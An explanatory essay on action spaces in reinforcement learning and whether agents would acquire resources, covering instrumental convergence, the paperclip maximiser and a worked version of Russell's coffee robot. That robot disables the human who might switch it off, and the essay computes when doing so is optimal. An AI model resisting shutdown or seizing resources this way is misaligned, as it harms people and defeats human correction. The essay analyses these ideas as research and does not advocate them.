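# Action spaces in formal models of reinforcement learning agents, and whether such agents would acquire resources

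## What is an action in a reinforcement learning model?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Researchers call the system an agent and call everything it interacts with the environment. They have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control robots, and more recently to train language models that operate computers. At each step, the agent picks one output from a set called its *action space*. Each element of that set is a *primitive action*, such as a joystick move or one token of text (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read and write).

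Researchers in a separate field, the study of risks from advanced AI, predict that capable agents would gather money, computing power or energy almost regardless of their goals. How that prediction bears on the theory depends on what the theory counts as an action, which is less obvious than the everyday word suggests.

### The loop and the Markov decision process

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard account in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Time runs in steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step *t* the agent receives a description of the environment's state, *S<sub>t</sub>*, and selects an action, *A<sub>t</sub>*. One step later it receives a reward, *R<sub>t+1</sub>*, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new state, *S<sub>t+1</sub>*, where the loop repeats. The steps can be successive moments of decision, with any amount of clock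 time between them.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) makes this loop exact. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a *transition function*, a rule for rewards and a *discount factor*. The transition function p(s′|s,a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that matters for the future has to be part of the state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies reward once for each step of delay. The agent's objective is the expected value of

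$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

A *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a|s) that the agent takes action a in state s. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest possible expected discounted reward. Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness.

Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The model has only two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also return to base and recharge. A search leaves a high battery high with probability α and a low battery low with probability β. Otherwise, the low battery runs out and a person has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

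Suppose that searching earns 2 per step and waiting earns 1, with α = 0.8, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" then has a value v that satisfies

$$v(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\,0.8\,v(\text{high}) + 0.2\,v(\text{low})\,], \qquad v(\text{low}) = 0.9\,v(\text{high}),$$

which gives v(high) ≈ 16.9. Searching in both states is worth about 14.4, and waiting forever is worth 10. Recharging earns nothing in itself. It belongs to the optimal policy purely because of the state it leads to.

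The robot's designer also left the option to recharge on a high battery out of the model, judging that it would always be foolish. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) observes that the field has a standard model of the environment, the MDP, but no agreed model of the agent. The list of actions is part of the environment model and so part of the problem statement, while the agent contributes the rule for choosing from the list.

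### How a policy produces an action

In a trained system the policy is usually a neural network, and its adjustable parameters, θ, determine the probabilities. Where the action space is a short list, the network computes a score h(s,a,θ) for each action, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{h(s,a,\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b,\theta)}}$$

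If four directions have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 11.48, gives probabilities of roughly 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. A random number generator then draws one direction. Training changes θ, which shifts probability toward actions that tended to precede high reward, but it does not add a fifth direction.

A motor voltage can take any value in a range, so a list will not do. A common solution is for the network to output the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, from which the software draws the action:

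$$\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The π under the square root is the ordinary constant, not the policy. With a mean of 3 volts and a standard deviation of 0.5, about two draws in three fall between 2.5 and 3.5 volts. An arm with several joints needs one draw for each motor. A Gaussian has no upper limit, so engineers typically clip the result to a range the hardware can handle.

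A language model uses softmax again, over a much longer list. For each token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 entries or more, the network computes a score from the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the lengthened text. This goes on until the draw yields a special end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply x₁…xₙ to a text s is the product of the separate draws:

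$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(x_i \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

In this view, the state is the text so far and the primitive action is a token. As long as the model is only writing, the transition function is trivial, because the next state is the old text with that token added to the end.

### One system, several action spaces

A language model's text usually triggers some further action. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark, each game offers some subset of five keys, an undo, and a click on one cell of a 64-by-64 grid. In its standard prompt, the foundation asks a language model to reply with its chosen action, and software carries out the last action named in the reply. A 400-token reply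 ending in the command for "left" is therefore 400 primitive actions at the level of text and one at the level of the game.

Many different replies end in the same command, and the game receives the same input from all of them. The model's policy at the level of the game is thus a sum over replies:

$$\pi_{\text{game}}(a \mid s) = \sum_{x\,:\,x \text{ names } a} P(x \mid s)$$

The token probabilities and the software that extracts commands from text together determine this second policy, which nobody trains or stores separately.

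People count the actions differently even at the level of the game. ARC Prize's developer documentation, *Actions*, lists a reset and seven numbered actions, the sixth of which needs coordinates from 0 to 63. *Sensi* (2026), which describes a game-playing agent built on a language model, accordingly writes the action space as a set of eight, a₀ to a₇. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) counts every clickable cell separately, giving 4 actions for games with arrow keys, 4,096 for games with clicks and 4,100 for games with both. A program that explores by trying every action once would take far longer with 4,100 actions than with 8.

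Another level often lies between the text and the game. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studies the harness, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and calls. A harness can request a single game action, but it can also request a whole sequence or run code that carries out a strategy the model has already found, so one line of text may produce fifty moves.

The level at which actions are defined affects how systems are scored. *ARC-AGI-3* defines an action as an input that affects the state of the game, and excludes reasoning steps and tool calls. Its score for a completed game level is the square of the ratio of the human's number of actions to the machine's, with a cap on the ratio. A system that needs 100 moves where a person needs 10 therefore gets 1%. A model can write ten thousand tokens of deliberation before each move without lowering its score. If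 the benchmark counted tokens, it might rank systems quite differently.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the general problem with an exercise about driving. The actions could be movements of the accelerator, wheel and brake, torques on the tires, twitches of the driver's muscles, or decisions about where to go. Sutton and Barto's working rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so even a robot's own motors are outside the agent. The rule narrows the options but doesn't settle the choice, and they describe such choices as more art than science.

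The *interface* is the choice of what counts as the agent's actions and what the agent observes. Changing the interface makes a different model, even if the task stays the same. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. If an experimenter adds an action that executes commands directly, this creates a new environment specification for the same underlying task.

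### Actions, courses of action and outcomes

A *course of action* is a sequence of primitive actions, which may depend on what the agent observes along the way. An *outcome* is a state of the environment, or a set of states, that a course of action brings about. In a maze, for example, pressing "left" is a primitive action, following a particular route is a course of action, and standing at the exit is an outcome.

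*ARC-AGI-3* describes a tool that makes the separation visible. The tool starts from a level's opening state, tries the valid actions, and draws a graph whose nodes are distinct game states and whose edges are actions. A course of action is a path through this graph. When two paths arrive at the same state, the tool merges them into one node, so many paths can lead to the same outcome. A state is *reachable* if some course of action leads to it with positive probability, but a given policy may still be unlikely to reach it. For example, the developers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the chance is 1 in 355 for the opening level of one game, which they made easy on purpose.

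The number of courses of action grows very fast with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 20-token sequences is

$$50{,}000^{20} = 5^{20} \times 10^{80} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{93},$$

or about 10⁹⁴. Twenty tokens is roughly the length of a short sentence. Four arrow keys over 20 steps already give 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion sequences, and 4,096 clickable cells give about 10⁷².

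These figures are for fixed sequences, which the agent chooses before it observes anything. Suppose instead that the agent sees one of two possible pictures after each press of an arrow key and can base its next move on everything it has seen. Over 20 steps there are then 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, situations in which it might have to choose, so there are 4 to the power of 1,048,575 possible plans, a number with more than 600,000 digits. A short list of primitive actions therefore allows an enormous range of behaviour, although most of these plans are pointless and nearly all the 20-token sequences are gibberish.

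People seldom plan in primitive actions, and researchers have long wanted agents that do not have to either. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) point out that goal-directed behaviour involves decisions on several overlapping time scales. Earlier theory allowed for actions that last many steps but treated each one as indivisible, so they proposed analysing these extended actions in terms of the lower-level actions that compose them. A plan can then include "go to the door" as a single choice, even though the agent carries it out as a series of steps.

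### What the definitions fix in advance

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that never stop learning, but whose possible actions and observations are fixed from the start. Its first definition is of an interface, which consists of a countable set of at least two actions and a countable set of at least one observation. A history is a finite sequence of action–observation pairs from those sets. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next observation, and an agent is a function that takes a history and returns probabilities over the actions.

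A countable set can be infinite, but it cannot contain every value in a continuous range, so a motor voltage fits this definition only after rounding, which a digital controller does anyway. Sutton and Barto's chapter assumes that all its sets are finite.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has the same feature in a more extreme setting. It is an idealisation of a perfectly general learner, and no computer can run it. At each step AIXI outputs an action from a set 𝒜 and receives a percept *e*, which is an observation together with a reward *r*. It considers every program *q* that could be generating its percepts, gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length ℓ(*q*), and picks the action that promises the most total reward up to the end of its lifespan, *m*:

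$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t\in\mathcal{A}} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m\in\mathcal{A}} \sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here *U* is a universal computer that runs the program *q* on the agent's actions. The environment may be anything computable, and AIXI doesn't know at the start which environment it faces. But every maximum in the formula ranges over the same 𝒜, so AIXI is given its possible outputs and has to learn only what they do. Similarly, *Sensi* notes that an agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game gets the list of actions without their meanings.

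The actions available to an agent can vary from state to state, but the rule that determines which actions each state allows is fixed as part of the model from the beginning. Sutton and Barto's robot can recharge only when its battery is low, and ARC Prize tells developers to check after every step which game actions are currently valid. After a lost game, the only valid action is the reset. An agent that gains actions nobody listed at the outset needs a different treatment.

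### Instrumental convergence

The prediction that agents would gather resources came from outside this formalism. Computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an influential statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems of many different designs would share certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone specifically counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, keep their goals from being altered, protect themselves and acquire resources. He reasoned that every computation and physical act uses space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. As an example, he wrote that a robot built only to play chess would, unless carefully designed, resist being switched off, break into other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

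The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that a few instrumental goals would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many kinds of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, preserving one's goals, better cognition, better technology and *resource acquisition*, which means gaining control of things, such as money, computing power or energy, that increase what an agent can bring about. Both authors argue informally from what would be useful to an agent, and neither specifies an action space. Some readers have therefore objected that acquiring resources is not an action such an agent could choose.

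## Must acquiring resources be on the list of actions?

People who build reinforcement learning systems have a practical reason to doubt Omohundro and Bostrom's predictions. One of them explained it in a dispute over *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay which argues that trained agents do not, in general, aim at reward. On this practitioner's account, a standard agent only picks among the actions available in its current state to collect more reward, and it takes as given the reward function a programmer wrote. When it reaches the end of its maze, it doesn't look for other pursuits or rewrite its reward function, because its action space includes no actions for doing either.

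The practitioner was writing about reward and new pursuits, but the argument also applies to resources. A program that steers through a maze can only go north, south, east or west, so it can't open a bank account. More intelligence wouldn't change this, because even a perfect policy for the maze only chooses among those four directions. The argument doesn't assume that agents behave well. The same practitioner warned that if the agent earns a point for every step closer to the exit, it may settle in a dead end an inch away from it. Programmers also often don't know the best route and use the agent's runs to find it, but in both cases the agent is only moving within the maze.

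"Not on the list" could mean at least four things:

- No primitive action is called "acquire resources".
- No course of action leads to a state in which the agent has more resources.
- Such a course of action exists, but the agent's model of the world doesn't represent where it leads.
- Such a course of action exists, but the agent never tries it in training and so never learns to take it.

The missing name is harmless. Any of the other three can really stop an agent from acquiring anything.

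### Building large actions out of small ones

A complex activity need not be a single item on an agent's list of actions, because the agent can carry it out through a sequence of simpler ones. *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* (2021) explains that a reinforcement learning agent would write a poem by writing down words, and would design another agent by writing down pieces of code. Any finite list of actions can even be reduced to two, 0 and 1, without changing which behaviour is optimal.

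Take an MDP with *n* actions, where *n* is at least 2, and give each action a binary codeword of length

$$k = \lceil \log_2 n \rceil,$$

which is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, rounded up. There are 2<sup>k</sup> strings of that length, which is at least *n*. If some are left over, let them repeat actions that already have a codeword.

A state of the new model is a pair (s, w), where s is a state of the old model and w is a buffer, initially empty, that holds the bits entered so far. Each of the first k − 1 presses of 0 or 1 adds that bit to the buffer, gives a reward of 0 and leaves s unchanged. The k-th press completes the string, which software decodes into an action a. The state s then changes to s′ with the old model's probability p(s′|s,a), the agent receives the old model's reward, and the buffer empties. Because the buffer is part of the state, the Markov property still holds, so the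 new model is also an MDP.

One old step now takes k presses. To keep the agent as patient as it was, set the new discount factor to λ = γ<sup>1/k</sup>, so that λ<sup>k</sup> = γ. The reward that had weight γ<sup>t</sup> in the old model now arrives after k − 1 further presses within its step, and the discounted total becomes

$$\check G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \lambda^{tk+k-1} R_{t+1} = \lambda^{k-1} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R_{t+1} = \lambda^{k-1} G.$$

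Every total shrinks by the same positive factor, so the ranking of behaviours can't change.

It remains to check that the two models allow the same behaviours. Given an old policy, let the new agent press bit b with probability

$$\check\pi(b \mid s,w) = \frac{\Pr(\text{codeword begins with } wb \mid s)}{\Pr(\text{codeword begins with } w \mid s)}.$$

(If the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches that buffer by its own choices, and any optimal continuation will do.) Multiplying these fractions over the k presses cancels everything except the probability of the whole codeword, which is the probability of the old action. Conversely, any rule for pressing buttons gives a probability for each codeword, just as token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a reply. An optimal policy for either model therefore translates into an optimal policy for the other.

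Majeed and Hutter (2020), in *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version that also covers environments where the whole history matters. They also show that a policy within λ<sup>k−1</sup>ε of the best value in the two-button model is within ε of the best value in the original, so near-optimal behaviour carries over. They wanted to improve the bound for one method of compressing an agent's history into a limited set of states. That bound grows exponentially with the number of actions, but with two buttons it grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. The two-button model requires a longer planning horizon.

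Even large action spaces require few presses per action. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) counts 362 options for the first player in Go, made up of 19 × 19 points and a pass. Eight presses can encode 256 options and nine can encode 512, so a Go program could play with nine presses per move. Each board position would become 511 states, one for each possible content of the buffer. A language model with 50,000 tokens would need sixteen presses per token.

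Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot makes the bearing on resources plain, since its resource is energy. With a low battery it can search, wait or recharge, so two bits are enough. Let 00 mean search and 01 mean wait, and let both 10 and 11 mean recharge. With a high battery, where recharging isn't allowed, the spare strings repeat "wait". The new discount factor is √0.9, about 0.949. From a high battery, the values become:

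| Policy | Original actions | Two buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Search when high, recharge when low | 16.9 | 16.1 |
| Search in both states | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Wait in both states | 10.0 | 9.5 |

The original model includes "recharge" as an action. The new model has two buttons, neither of which means "get energy", but the optimal robot still recharges exactly as it does in the original.

### What the transition function has to supply

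The construction copies the old transition function, so the agent can't reach any outcome it couldn't reach before. For example, if no sequence of moves in a maze leads to money, no sequence of bits does either.

Even so, the names of the actions don't reliably show which states an agent can reach. Suppose the robot's designer deletes "recharge", leaving only searching and waiting. The robot can still be recharged, though no action on the list suggests it, because whoever rescues it from a flat battery also sends it out again with a high one. With the other numbers unchanged, the best policy is now to search in both states, even with a penalty of 3 for each rescue. Waiting when the battery is low would reduce the value from 14.4 to 13.6. If a flat battery ended the run instead, no policy could get the robot recharged.

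So to apply the objection to a particular agent, one has to check which states the agent can reach, a detail that stories about paperclip-making machines and coffee-fetching robots tend to leave out. A program can also produce a plan without its outputs being connected to anything that would carry the plan out. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) discusses imitation learners, which are programs that learn to predict what a human would do. To predict a human planner, such a program might contain a routine that works out how to manufacture computers by pressing keys, where the keystrokes would send emails and access a bank account. But the routine only outputs a list of keystrokes, so no computers are manufactured unless something sends the emails.

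The transition function in the formal model can also differ from the real one. The designer of a Go program models the environment as a board and an opponent's replies. In an actual match, the program's moves appear on a screen in front of a person and have effects that the model leaves out.

### Why AlphaGo doesn't make threats

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top professional Go players, never arranges its stones to spell out a threat and frighten its opponent into resigning. Its action space allows this, since every stone in the message would be an ordinary move. Neither unlimited computing time nor a larger board would change its behavior. The most likely explanation is that AlphaGo's model of the game doesn't include an opponent who can read or feel fear.

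The design of its successors supports this. AlphaZero was given perfect knowledge of the rules, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Its search uses them to simulate the positions that follow from a series of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. However deep it goes, such a search would treat a row of stones that spells a word as just a weak position. The later MuZero has to learn the rules during self-play, and *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes that it plans using only this learned model. A learned model could in principle include more than the rules, but MuZero trains against a copy of itself, so there is nobody to intimidate. The original AlphaGo did start from records of human games, but those contain the players' moves and nothing about how they felt.

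If the training opponent accurately simulated a person who might resign in fear, threats would sometimes lead to wins, and a program might well learn to make them. It would still have to produce a whole message by chance first, which would be difficult, unless shorter or cruder patterns also worked a little.

An experiment with Go programs comes fairly close to this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. These adversaries could only place stones or pass, like any player. They trained on games against KataGo, and when planning they predicted its moves with KataGo's network, whereas ordinary self-play programs predict the opponent's moves with their own. One adversary, trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, won 99.9% of its games against a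 KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when doing so could make it lose. A second adversary learned to trick it into losing a large ring of stones, and won 95.7% of games against a version that searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. They had the usual moves but planned with a model of one particular opponent, and they found strategies that no good player would use. The experiment changed both the training games and the model used in planning, so it can't separate their effects, and tricking a program into a blunder is very different from frightening a person. But it does show that knowing which moves an agent has tells us little about how it will use them.

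The AlphaGo example suggests a reassuring view of some other systems. Suppose a program gives stock tips and can request pages from Wikipedia. If it learned about web requests only by fetching articles, its model would presumably not include any security holes the real servers had. The example is much less reassuring about a language model, because its training text describes servers, security holes, bank accounts and people who fall for tricks. These are all in its model of the world, though they may not be in its model of what its own outputs do.

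### Two models of what a choice affects

Cohen and Hutter use that distinction to answer an argument they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The argument is roughly that good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to, so an advanced predictor may contain a part, which they call a subagent, that makes these decisions with the goal of predicting accurately. Under this argument, the subagent will try to gain complete control over humanity and its resources, because most goals are easier to achieve with such control.

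A subagent needs a model of what its choices lead to in order to choose, and Cohen and Hutter compare two such models. In Model N, a choice affects the computation now running and nothing after that computation ends. In Model M, a choice sets the state of a particular computer on Earth, and it can affect the rest of the planet through side channels, which are unintended physical effects of running the hardware.

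Both models fit everything the subagent has observed. Engineers design computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside the computer until it delivers its output, and an accidental exception is very unlikely. The subagent also has no use for effects that come after its prediction, because by then its goal has been met or missed. If Model N is much simpler, then by Occam's razor the subagent will hardly consider Model M. It won't see its choices as affecting the outside world, so it has no reason to look for the side channel that would prove it wrong.

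One reply is that Model M requires nothing extra, because a program that predicts humans must contain a lot of information about Earth, and Earth contains the computer. Cohen and Hutter agree that the subagent needs to understand the outside world under either model. But to choose, an agent must work out what would follow even from the options it will reject, and a description of Earth covers only the choice that actually occurs. Model M therefore needs an extra rule, not supplied by the physics inside the model, that finds the right computer in the description of Earth and overwrites its state with the option being considered.

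AIXI's way of weighting hypotheses gives a rough idea of how strong the argument is. If the shortest program for Model M is *c* bits longer than the one for Model N, then

$$\frac{P(M \mid \text{data})}{P(N \mid \text{data})} = 2^{-c} \times \frac{P(\text{data} \mid M)}{P(\text{data} \mid N)}.$$

As long as both models predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and more data doesn't change their relative weights. With *c* = 20, Model M gets about a millionth of the weight of Model N. Predictive accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the possibility that Model M is right can add at most about a millionth to an option's expected accuracy. A plan to take over the world would therefore be worth trying only if, according to Model N, it would lower accuracy by no more than about a millionth.

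Under this formula, a single observation that Model M expects, and to which Model N gives odds of one in a billion, would more than cancel the 20 bits. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the subagent has never seen its choices affect the outside world. That premise is plausible for a program that predicts the next word in a fixed archive, but false for an agent that sends a command to a server and then reads the reply. The size of *c* is also uncertain. A program whose training data describes computers, software and AI systems in great detail may need only a short addition to get from Model N to Model M.

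*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) contains an earlier, formal version of the simplicity argument, applied to a reinforcement learning agent named BoMAI, which acts in episodes. In the paper, a world-model is "benign" if, roughly, it doesn't represent an episode's reward as the result of outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. BoMAI penalises world-models for using memory. As the penalty becomes extreme, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. This result assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign takes more memory than the true environment. The paper's evidence is that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, which is fairly weak evidence about how an advanced agent would model its own influence.

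It's also unclear how much of this applies to the language models that people now use. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading ones as reinforcement learning agents that a training penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. If training rewards such a system for the results of its outputs, a part of the system that predicts those results is useful, so training favors developing one.

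A system can also represent its effects without pursuing them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson, Cohen and colleagues propose a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own published outputs. To make it safe, they rely on a training process that gives it no stake in which effects occur. So representing a state in which one has more money is necessary for deliberately pursuing that state, but not sufficient.

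### Sequences that training never tries

An agent can also acquire resources without any model of them, if it stumbles on a course of action that pays and training reinforces it. This is how the simplest policy gradient methods work, and a note added in September 2023 limits *Reward is not the optimization target* to that family. These methods change the parameters θ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta) \right],$$

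where τ is one run of the agent under its present policy, R(τ) is the total reward of that run, and J is the expected total. In practice, the software estimates this average from the runs that the agent has actually made. A sequence that occurs in none of the runs contributes nothing, however much reward lies at the end of it, and a long, specific sequence may be so improbable that it never occurs.

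The practitioner who raised the objection gives the example of a maze with one exit and two million decisions, 99% of which end in an impasse. The agent never finds the way out, even though every step of it is on the list. Designers can reward partial progress, begin with simple mazes, or use more computing power, but these remedies also make unintended sequences easier to learn. An agent in a simulated economy might never discover a fifty-step scheme to corner a market if the reward came only at the end, but it could learn it one step at a time if every small profit earned a little reward.

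Agents can get around this limit in two other ways. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one changes its behaviour in others, and it can produce a sequence of actions that never occurred in training. An agent that plans can evaluate sequences without performing them, as AlphaZero does when it examines a line of play it has never played. The limit is therefore strictest for an agent that starts from random parameters, doesn't plan, and has experienced only one environment. A maze-solver may fit that description, but a language model doesn't, because it has already learned from text in which people earn money, rent servers and talk others into helping them.

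## May a thought experiment leave the actions unspecified?

The best-known story about a machine that gathers resources is that of the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary agent whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it ends by turning factories, and then everything else, into paperclips or machines that make them. The story leaves the agent's actions unspecified, so they could be moving a robot arm, sending emails or pressing one of two buttons.

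Stripped of its scenery, the example is a conditional. If two courses of action are available, and the agent expects one of them to lead to more paperclips, it takes that one. With 𝒞 for the set of courses of action open to the agent, its choice is

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,\mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}[\text{paperclips} \mid c].$$

The expectation is the agent's own and may be mistaken, so the example doesn't require perfect foresight.

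Defenders of the example say it isolates the effect of a goal, even though it leaves the actions unspecified. Suppose the software that runs a factory has three options. It can carry on and make 1 million clips this year, close the factory for a month to install faster machines and make 1.8 million, or give its wire to a school and make none. A paperclip maximiser installs the machines, while an agent that cares only about the school gives away the wire. Both agents have the same options, so the difference in their behaviour comes entirely from their goals. This holds whether installing the machines takes keystrokes or arm movements.

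This reply is correct but incomplete, because the formula doesn't specify which options 𝒞 contains. If they all lead to the same number of clips, a clip maximiser has no reason to prefer one to another.

A thought experiment may omit a detail if every plausible way of filling it in would leave the answer unchanged. For example, a physicist can work out how long a hammer takes to fall to the floor without mentioning the air. The same calculation is useless for a feather, because the air largely determines how a feather falls.

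The paperclip example can leave the agent's actions unspecified when it is used to show that a goal which never mentions power or money can still give an agent a reason to take them, wherever taking them would produce more clips. This is true whatever the details of the agent's outputs. But whether a particular paperclip-making system would take over a steelworks depends on what the system can affect and what it expects to happen, and the example specifies neither.

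### The coffee robot

In September 2019, several well-known researchers argued over a similar example in public comments on an article by Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. LeCun and Zador had argued that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

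Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, replied with a toy MDP. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the agent will necessarily press the button, however small the chance that the human would interfere. He said this requires no built-in hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

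Russell didn't write the model out, but it takes only a few lines. Let a delivered cup be worth 1. If the robot goes straight for the coffee, the human switches it off with probability *p*, and otherwise it delivers the cup within one step. If it presses the button, it pays a cost *c*, the human can no longer interfere, and the robot delivers the cup one step later. With discount factor γ, the two values are

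$$V(\text{go}) = 1 - p, \qquad V(\text{press}) = -c + \gamma,$$

so pressing is optimal exactly when

$$c < p - (1 - \gamma).$$

Russell's "however small" therefore holds if pressing the button carries no penalty and the delay doesn't matter (c = 0 and γ = 1). With γ = 0.99, the delay alone reduces the coffee's value to the robot by 1%. If the human would interfere less than 1% of the time, the robot should leave the button alone even when c = 0.

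Longer tasks change the result because they give the human more chances to interfere. Every row of the table uses γ = 0.99. In the last row, the robot delivers a cup at every step while it is running, so the value of never pressing satisfies V = (1 − p)(1 + γV).

| Task | Chance of switch-off per step | Value of never pressing | Value of pressing first | Pressing is optimal if it costs less than |
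|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cup, one step away | 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 − c | 0.04 |
| One cup, one step away | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 − c | never optimal |
| One cup, ten steps away | 0.5% | 0.8689 | 0.9044 − c | 0.0355 |
| A cup at every step, indefinitely | 5% | 16.0 | 99.0 − c | 83.0 |

LeCun's first point against Russell was that once the robot has brought the coffee, it has no reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. That is true in the first three rows. In the last row, the task never ends, and the robot would give up as many as 83 cups to get rid of the human. Whether the task is to bring one cup or a steady supply matters far more than the chance of being switched off, and "fetch the coffee" could describe either task.

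### Would pressing be optimal, and would anyone build the robot?

Zador asked who says that switching off the human is optimal. Unless the robot is all-powerful, he argued, killing people carries a considerable risk that they will retaliate, or that they will have built other robots to protect themselves. The model can include this. If pressing the button leads people to stop the robot before it reaches the coffee with probability *r*, then

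$$V(\text{press}) = -c + \gamma(1 - r).$$

In the first row of the table, a free button is now worth pressing only if *r* is below about 4%. For an office robot that attacked someone, *r* would surely be higher than that, so on these numbers Zador is right about the one-cup robot.

Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. In the model this is a third action, and the robot prefers it if it carries a smaller penalty than pressing the button. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can ever switch off. Zador's argument does more to undermine the prediction that the robot would kill than the prediction that it would protect itself. Russell also protested that he had only described what was optimal in the MDP he defined. He said that changing the numbers was like denying that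 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3.

LeCun's main objection was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He also expected designers to be able to add terms to the objective when something unforeseen went wrong. As a last resort, he thought a second machine built specifically to stop the first would win if it had similar computing resources.

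In the toy model, a safeguard term stops the robot from pressing the button if the penalty exceeds 0.04 in the first row or 83 in the last. The designer also has to penalise every other course of action with the same effect. If the robot loses points for pressing the button but not for locking the human out of the kitchen, it locks the door. Designers can easily check for this in an MDP with two or three actions, but they have much more to check in a system that writes its own plans.

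Russell's best evidence that people do choose bad objectives came from LeCun. As an example of people correcting an objective, LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that Facebook had needed to stop because it had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since people did make the mistake but were able to correct it because the system didn't resist.

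Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, concluded that the dispute was over whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objective and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing it, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun proposed that equally powerful AI systems could set the objectives. Bengio warned that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, and that training a system against a fixed judge doesn't work well.

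By the test above, Russell's example is a fair answer to the article. One example is enough to show that self-protection doesn't require a built-in drive, whatever the details of the button. (Alexander Turner and colleagues later proved theorems about how common such cases are.) But the example fails as a forecast about a real robot, because Russell doesn't specify the length of the task, what the robot loses by pressing the button, or the chance of retaliation, and any of these can change whether the robot protects itself.

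### Two robots with one name

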